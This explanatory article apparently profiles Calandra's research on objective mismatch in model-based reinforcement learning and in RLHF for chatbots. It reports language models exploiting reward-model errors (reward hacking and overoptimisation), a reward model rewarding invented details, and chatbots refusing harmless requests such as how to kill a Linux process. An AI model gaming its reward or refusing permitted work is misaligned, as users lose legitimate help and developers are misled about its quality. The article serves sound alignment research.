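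In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made a good cartpole model worse at control. The original model earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and had a log-likelihood of 4.827. The researchers searched for changes to the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a large penalty if the log-likelihood fell. The altered model earned only 98 over five trials, while its log-likelihood rose slightly. The two models led to similar plans except around step 25, where a small change in the predictions had a large effect on the actions.

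This proves that a high log-likelihood does not guarantee good control. It does not show how often ordinary training produces a model that has a high log-likelihood but controls badly, because the search was designed to find one. The wider evidence comes from only two simulated tasks and one algorithm, and the tests during training covered only cartpole. The researchers called the experiments an initial exploration and wanted to see the effect measured in other algorithms.

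### Ways to reduce the mismatch

Lambert and colleagues proposed making the model concentrate on the states that matter for the task. They multiplied each data point's contribution to the training error by a weight:

ω = c e⁻ᵈ

Here c is a constant and d is the distance from the data point to the best trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that solves the task best. If c is 1, the weight is 1 for a point on the trajectory, 0.37 at distance 1, and 0.05 at distance 3.

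On cartpole, this improved control when data were scarce but made results more variable with larger datasets. Models trained only on points very close to the best trajectory controlled the cart worse, because it strayed into states their training data didn't cover.

The main flaw is that an engineer has to know the best trajectory beforehand, which means having already solved much of the problem. The reward is easier to obtain, but weighting by it would favour states near the goal and neglect the path there. The team suggested estimating the trajectory and the weights together as the robot learns, but left that for future work.

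Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) sorted 46 papers on the same problem into four families in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Calandra co-authored. *Distribution correction* adjusts training for the difference between the data and the situations the current policy encounters, usually by giving relevant data more weight. *Control-as-inference* treats learning the model and learning the policy as one probability problem. It assumes that the robot succeeds and works out which actions would lead to that success. *Value-equivalence* trains the model to predict how much reward a future state will lead to, so the model can ignore details that don't affect reward. *Differentiable planning* builds the planner into the trainable program, so the computer can trace a poor result back through the plan and correct the model directly.

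Value-equivalence was the most common approach, and it includes MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a very high level. In 2017, Calandra helped develop an early method related to differentiable planning. It used Bayesian optimisation, the technique from his thesis, to adjust a dynamics model based on how well the resulting controller performed. According to the survey, this method was hard to extend to large models.

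All four families give up some of the benefits of an ordinary dynamics model. A model trained to support good decisions on one task may be wrong about other aspects of the world. This makes it harder for engineers to inspect the model for faults, and the model may not work on a new task. Wei and colleagues leave open how a model's accuracy affects whether it works on new tasks.

### When accuracy does help

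The survey also gives the main theoretical reason for making models accurate. A known result limits how wrong a model's estimate of a policy's total reward can be:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ C√εₘ + 2C√εₚ, where C = √2 γR / (1 − γ)²

J(π) is the total reward that policy π would collect in reality, and Ĵ(π) is the total that the model predicts. εₘ is an upper limit on the model's average error in the situations that the data cover, and εₚ is an upper limit on how far π differs from the policy that collected the data. R is the largest possible reward in one step, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If εₘ and εₚ are both small enough, a policy that does well in simulation will also do well in reality.

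In practice, these conditions are hard to meet. With γ at 0.99, C is about 14,000 times R, while the robot can collect at most 100 times R in total reward. To reduce the first term to a tenth of that maximum, εₘ would have to be about 0.0000005. A model with limited capacity may never become that accurate, even with endless data. The second term is small only if the new policy stays close to the old one, but the robot is learning in order to improve on the old policy, preferably quickly.

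The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error. Reducing εₘ lowers this limit, but the actual error can still rise or fall within it, so the theorem is compatible with the weak correlations on cartpole.

### Do current world models have the same problem?

Researchers now often call learned dynamics models *world models*, especially when the models work from camera images. Many predict a compressed description of the next image instead of the image itself. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), Cheung and He tested whether better predictions improve planning in one such model.

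They trained it further on a simulated task of pushing a block. The first extra pass through the data cut the prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94%. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11%, but success stayed about the same. Across the 15 versions saved after those passes, from three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. This was not just because the task had become too easy, since success also stopped improving after the first pass from starting positions with little training data, where it began at 80%. On a navigation task, a 93% cut in error brought no detectable gain.

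These results suggest that rough accuracy matters but further refinement may not. However, the tests could not reliably detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points, and they covered only one small model in simulation.

The distance to the goal may matter too. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of the same type of model on the navigation task. More accurate versions did better when the goal was 25 steps away. At 100 steps, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, although each version was trained only once.

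*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the quality of a plan depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the computer considers. Average error can fall while that gap stays the same. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) illustrates the point with an experiment in which researchers added noise to a model's prediction of a variable that indicated which goal was active. The simulated agent failed in 43 of 240 attempts, 35 of them by walking into a hazard, but the model's total error did not indicate these failures.

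Models that generate video raise a similar problem, because a realistic video can still show the wrong result of an action. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that visual quality alone did not ensure success, and that how well the video followed the robot's commands mattered more. The best world model still raised success from 50% to 65% in a task of identifying partly hidden objects.

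Other recent results suggest that accuracy helps. *ε-WM* (2026) compared 11 models using the same planner on a simulated robot with failing joints. The planner earned the most reward with the most accurate model. The study measured error over several steps, which is closer to how a planner uses a model. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, found that better models led to better policies across 26 Atari games. Kim's models learned to predict both images and rewards, which may have reduced the mismatch.

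Evidence from physical robots is scarcer. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) studied a related problem on a real arm, using imitation policies, which copy a person's actions, instead of dynamics models. More demonstrations reduced the error and raised the success rate of every type of policy. But across types, lower error was associated with worse performance, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

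Cheung and He recommend testing a world model on the task itself before calling it better. On a physical robot, those tests use some of the trials the model was supposed to save.

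## What has he argued about aligning language models?

In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Nathan Lambert and Calandra applied the idea of objective mismatch to chatbots. Companies train language models to give answers that people like, but the training relies on a learned score instead of people's own judgement. Lambert and Calandra argued that a higher score does not reliably mean a better model, and that the method will fall short of its promise until researchers fix this mismatch.

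### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent, but a likely continuation of a question isn't always a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further in three steps.

First, people see a request and two possible replies, and choose the better reply. The company usually gives them detailed instructions about what to value.

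Second, engineers use these choices to train a **reward model**, usually a language model modified to output a single number. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce this loss:

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Here r_chosen is the score of the answer that people preferred, and r_rejected is the score of the other one. Suppose the two scores are 1 and 0. If the preferred answer has the higher score, the loss is 0.31. If it has the lower score, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes its score up and the other down. Only the difference matters, and a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer that answer. (The preprint of *The Alignment Ceiling* prints the two scores in the opposite order. This looks like a slip, since it would teach the model to favour rejected answers.)

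Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. The language model is now the policy. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

In this formula, r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, and E is the average. KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

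π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and one scores a point higher. The solution makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.2. This happens even if the extra point is for something readers don't value. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

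### The argument of "The Alignment Ceiling"

Lambert and Calandra posted their preprint on 31 October 2023 and revised it in February 2024. It is a position paper with no new experiments. They argue that RLHF could make language models safe, personalised and effective, but only if researchers solve objective mismatch. They do not measure the ceiling mentioned in the title or estimate how close any model is to it.

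In the 2020 experiments on simulated robots, the learned dynamics model could be wrong, but the environment supplied the true reward. With language models, the result of adding a word to a text is entirely predictable, but no environment supplies a true reward. The reward model is estimated from people's comparisons, and those people may not want the same things as the eventual users. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF Book course notes describes this as the same mismatch "one level up".

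A robot's reward can also leave out something its designer cares about. But if the designer chooses walking speed as the goal, anyone can measure it, while there is no equivalent measurement of how helpful an answer is.

Lambert and Calandra examine three links between the parts of this process.

A policy can gain reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, so a reward model that makes high scores easy to reach may be a poor one. Yet engineers commonly assume that a model is improving as long as its reward rises, and they spend extra computing power looking for training runs in which it rises steadily. Lambert and Calandra thought the link between reward model and policy involved the most engineering and was probably the easiest to make progress on.

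Engineers test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training data. Lambert and Calandra reported that accuracy on these tests typically peaks at 60 to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. They doubted that reward models would ever reach 100% on such a complex task, and wanted researchers to find out how high accuracy could go for each type of preference data.

**Policy and evaluation.** Developers evaluate the finished model with maths problems, knowledge tests, or another language model acting as a judge. Each covers only part of what people use a chatbot for. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch, but that the mismatch is easiest to see here because researchers can plot the reward against test results during training.

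Lambert and Calandra cite everyday failures. Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. ChatGPT tended to be wordy, to hedge, and to refuse questions unnecessarily, and OpenAI acknowledged "cases of laziness" in one version. They attribute these failures to reward models that score some phrases too highly even though they don't help the user, such as safety warnings, so the policy learns to produce them.

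This is plausible, but they did not test whether mismatch caused these failures. A model might refuse too often because the people comparing answers were told to prefer cautious ones. Lambert and Calandra would count that as mismatch too, since the preference data would not match what users want. Their definition is so broad that almost any disappointing chatbot can serve as evidence for the thesis, which makes the thesis hard to test.

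#### Would a simpler method solve it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on human choices without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same request, so the last term is the same for both and cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one score from the other. Training can then adjust the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

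Lambert and Calandra accept that DPO largely removes the first link, because it combines the reward model and the policy into one model. Choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain just as difficult. Combining the two models also makes each harder to study separately.

#### Their proposed remedies

They first recommend testing reward models much more thoroughly, including for consistency and resistance to deliberate tricks. They call for better preference datasets, human evaluations that other researchers can repeat, and optimisation methods designed for language. They also propose using the reward model to guide the chatbot's choice of words as it answers.

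One suggestion, which comes directly from Calandra's robotics work, is to use several reward models to check each other, as PETS did with five dynamics models. Lambert and Calandra cite early evidence that this reduces the exploitation of errors, but also a study showing that some exploitation remains.

In their conclusion, they concede that the mismatch may exist because human preferences have no formal objective. If so, better engineering could reduce the mismatch but never give the reward model an exact target. They still argue that ChatGPT's success shows that the existing objective is "effective enough to be worth studying".

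### Do better reward models produce better chatbots?

Researchers have since tested reward models much more widely, and Lambert led the work on one of the main benchmarks, RewardBench. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. But the best predictor Frick's team found was a reward model's accuracy on human preferences, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*.

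*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, including Lambert, 2025) is a harder test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The team compared reward models' scores on the test with how well the models performed in two uses.

In the first, called best-of-N, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In the second, the team used 17 reward models for full RLHF training with PPO, the standard algorithm. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting models, even if the reward model scored high.

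The difference between best-of-N and RLHF fits Lambert and Calandra's argument. In best-of-N, the reward model scores answers that the language model already tends to write. In RLHF, the language model keeps changing, and it may start to write unusual answers that the reward model scores wrongly. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, three types of reward model did about equally well in best-of-N, but with two of them, the language model quickly got worse during PPO training.

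*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons for their choices. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after RLHF. All of them were between 73% and 76% accurate, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Also checking whether the models' reasons were sound predicted the results better.

### When the score rises and quality doesn't

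*Overoptimisation* means training a policy against a reward model for so long that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers usually study it by training the policy on a weaker reward model and using a stronger one to stand in for true quality.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did this with small language models from the Qwen and Llama families. Their measure of wasted progress was

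1 − (gain in true quality)/(gain in score)

This measure is 0 if all the gain is real and 1 if none of it is. After 600 training steps, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, so between about a third and three fifths of the gain was real. Quality mostly levelled off and did not collapse.

The team also compared two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, both 79.8% accurate. They asked the trained language models ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns.

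| Language model | Reward model used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, even invented ones. The Llama reward model favoured replies that explained how to look up an answer without giving one. Accuracy did not reveal this difference because it was identical for both models.

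This is some of the best evidence for Lambert and Calandra's diagnosis. Ordinary training produced two equally accurate reward models with opposite effects, whereas in the 2020 cartpole experiment the researchers had to search for a dynamics model that was just as accurate but controlled the cart badly. However, the language models had fewer than two billion parameters, and true quality was measured by averaging two larger reward models. Independent AI judges agreed with this measure on about 86% of comparisons.

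Quality did fall in other experiments, reported in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used rewards based on *rubrics*, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On unfamiliar medical questions, true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the training measure kept rising to 72%. On science questions, quality fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always do such damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model still ranks answers correctly if it gives them all the same number of extra points. The harmful errors are those that favour a particular kind of answer.

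Engineers can partly predict which kind a policy will move towards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast the effect of changing a reward model before any further training, using

change in a feature ≈ κ Cov(f, Δr)

Here f is the amount of a feature in an answer, such as the number of headings, Δr is how much the answer's score changes under the new reward model, and κ is a constant fitted to the data. If answers with more headings tend to gain more points, the covariance, Cov, is positive, and the policy should start to write more headings.

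In the main experiment, the formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and it explained 82% of their size. It also ranked the new reward models well by how much score and quality would diverge, but only over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking of the artificially altered reward models had reversed. The method could help engineers reject a bad reward model early, but they would still have to check the language model during training.

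Two other remedies have had limited success. Developers can retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the policy changes, which Lambert and Calandra noted OpenAI was doing with ChatGPT. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Developers can also have a stronger judge check some of the answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues found that frequent checks with mild penalties worked better than rare checks with severe ones.

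### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model. A program can compare a maths answer with the correct one, or run code to see whether it passes tests. The reward then comes from the task itself, as it does in a robot simulator.

Lambert and Calandra had already described running code and unit tests as early solutions. Later evidence suggests that rewards based on such checks avoid at least one side effect of preference training. Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of open models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. In each, headings, lists and similar formatting became more common during preference training, then stayed level in a final stage that used checkable rewards.

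Another mismatch is that the training problems may differ from those people care about. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measured this difference for two training datasets and six maths benchmarks. The version of the model that users receive may also differ slightly from the one in training, for example because it runs with less precise numbers. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that improving the training version therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in the deployed one.

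Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For those, developers often use rubrics and an AI judge, which brings back much of the original problem. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that writes research reports, found that the version with the highest training reward did not do best in the final tests, possibly because the judge in training differed from the judges in the tests. But among versions that started from the same model, reward and test results usually rose together.

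### RLHF worked anyway

The main objection to Lambert and Calandra's thesis is that RLHF produced useful chatbots while the mismatch was still unsolved. They acknowledged this, and later results support the objection. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before preference training. DPO raised the average to 60.3, and the best PPO run raised it further. Malik and colleagues found that a wide range of imperfect reward models worked about equally well. That weakens the link between accuracy and results, as Lambert and Calandra would expect, but it also means that a reward model can be good enough without being very accurate.

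Average test scores may still hide dissatisfied users. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer long answers, and each gains one point of satisfaction from them. Another 40 strongly prefer short answers, and each loses five points from long ones. If everyone picks their favourite, long answers win 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives them the higher score, but they lower average satisfaction by 1.4 points.

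Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) showed mathematically in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when users disagree, RLHF can produce a model that is far worse for the average user than the best one available. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* replies that the most extreme losses occur when the answers people compared differ from those the original language model tends to write, and so are not inherent in RLHF. This suggests that developers should collect comparisons of the model's own answers, though that would not settle how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

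The evidence so far supports Lambert and Calandra's diagnosis better than their prediction. Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different chatbots, but RLHF has already delivered some of the benefits that Lambert and Calandra said depended on solving the mismatch. Nobody has measured how much more it could deliver.

### Public statements on robots and society

Calandra's other public comments on the effects of his work are brief and mostly about robots. When he joined TU Dresden in March 2023, he told CeTI he hoped robots that understand and adapt to their surroundings would be useful in medicine and agriculture. He added he had loved Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a child and still wondered when such machines would become part of everyday life.

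According to CeTI's *Towards intelligent robots*, he stressed in his inaugural lecture that people should be able to understand robots' decisions. He held the Chair of Explainable Artificial Intelligence at the time. CeTI's *The cradle of the robots of tomorrow*, an undated interview summary, describes his hope that artificial touch will help people with artificial limbs. None of these accounts includes his views on AI risk or regulation.
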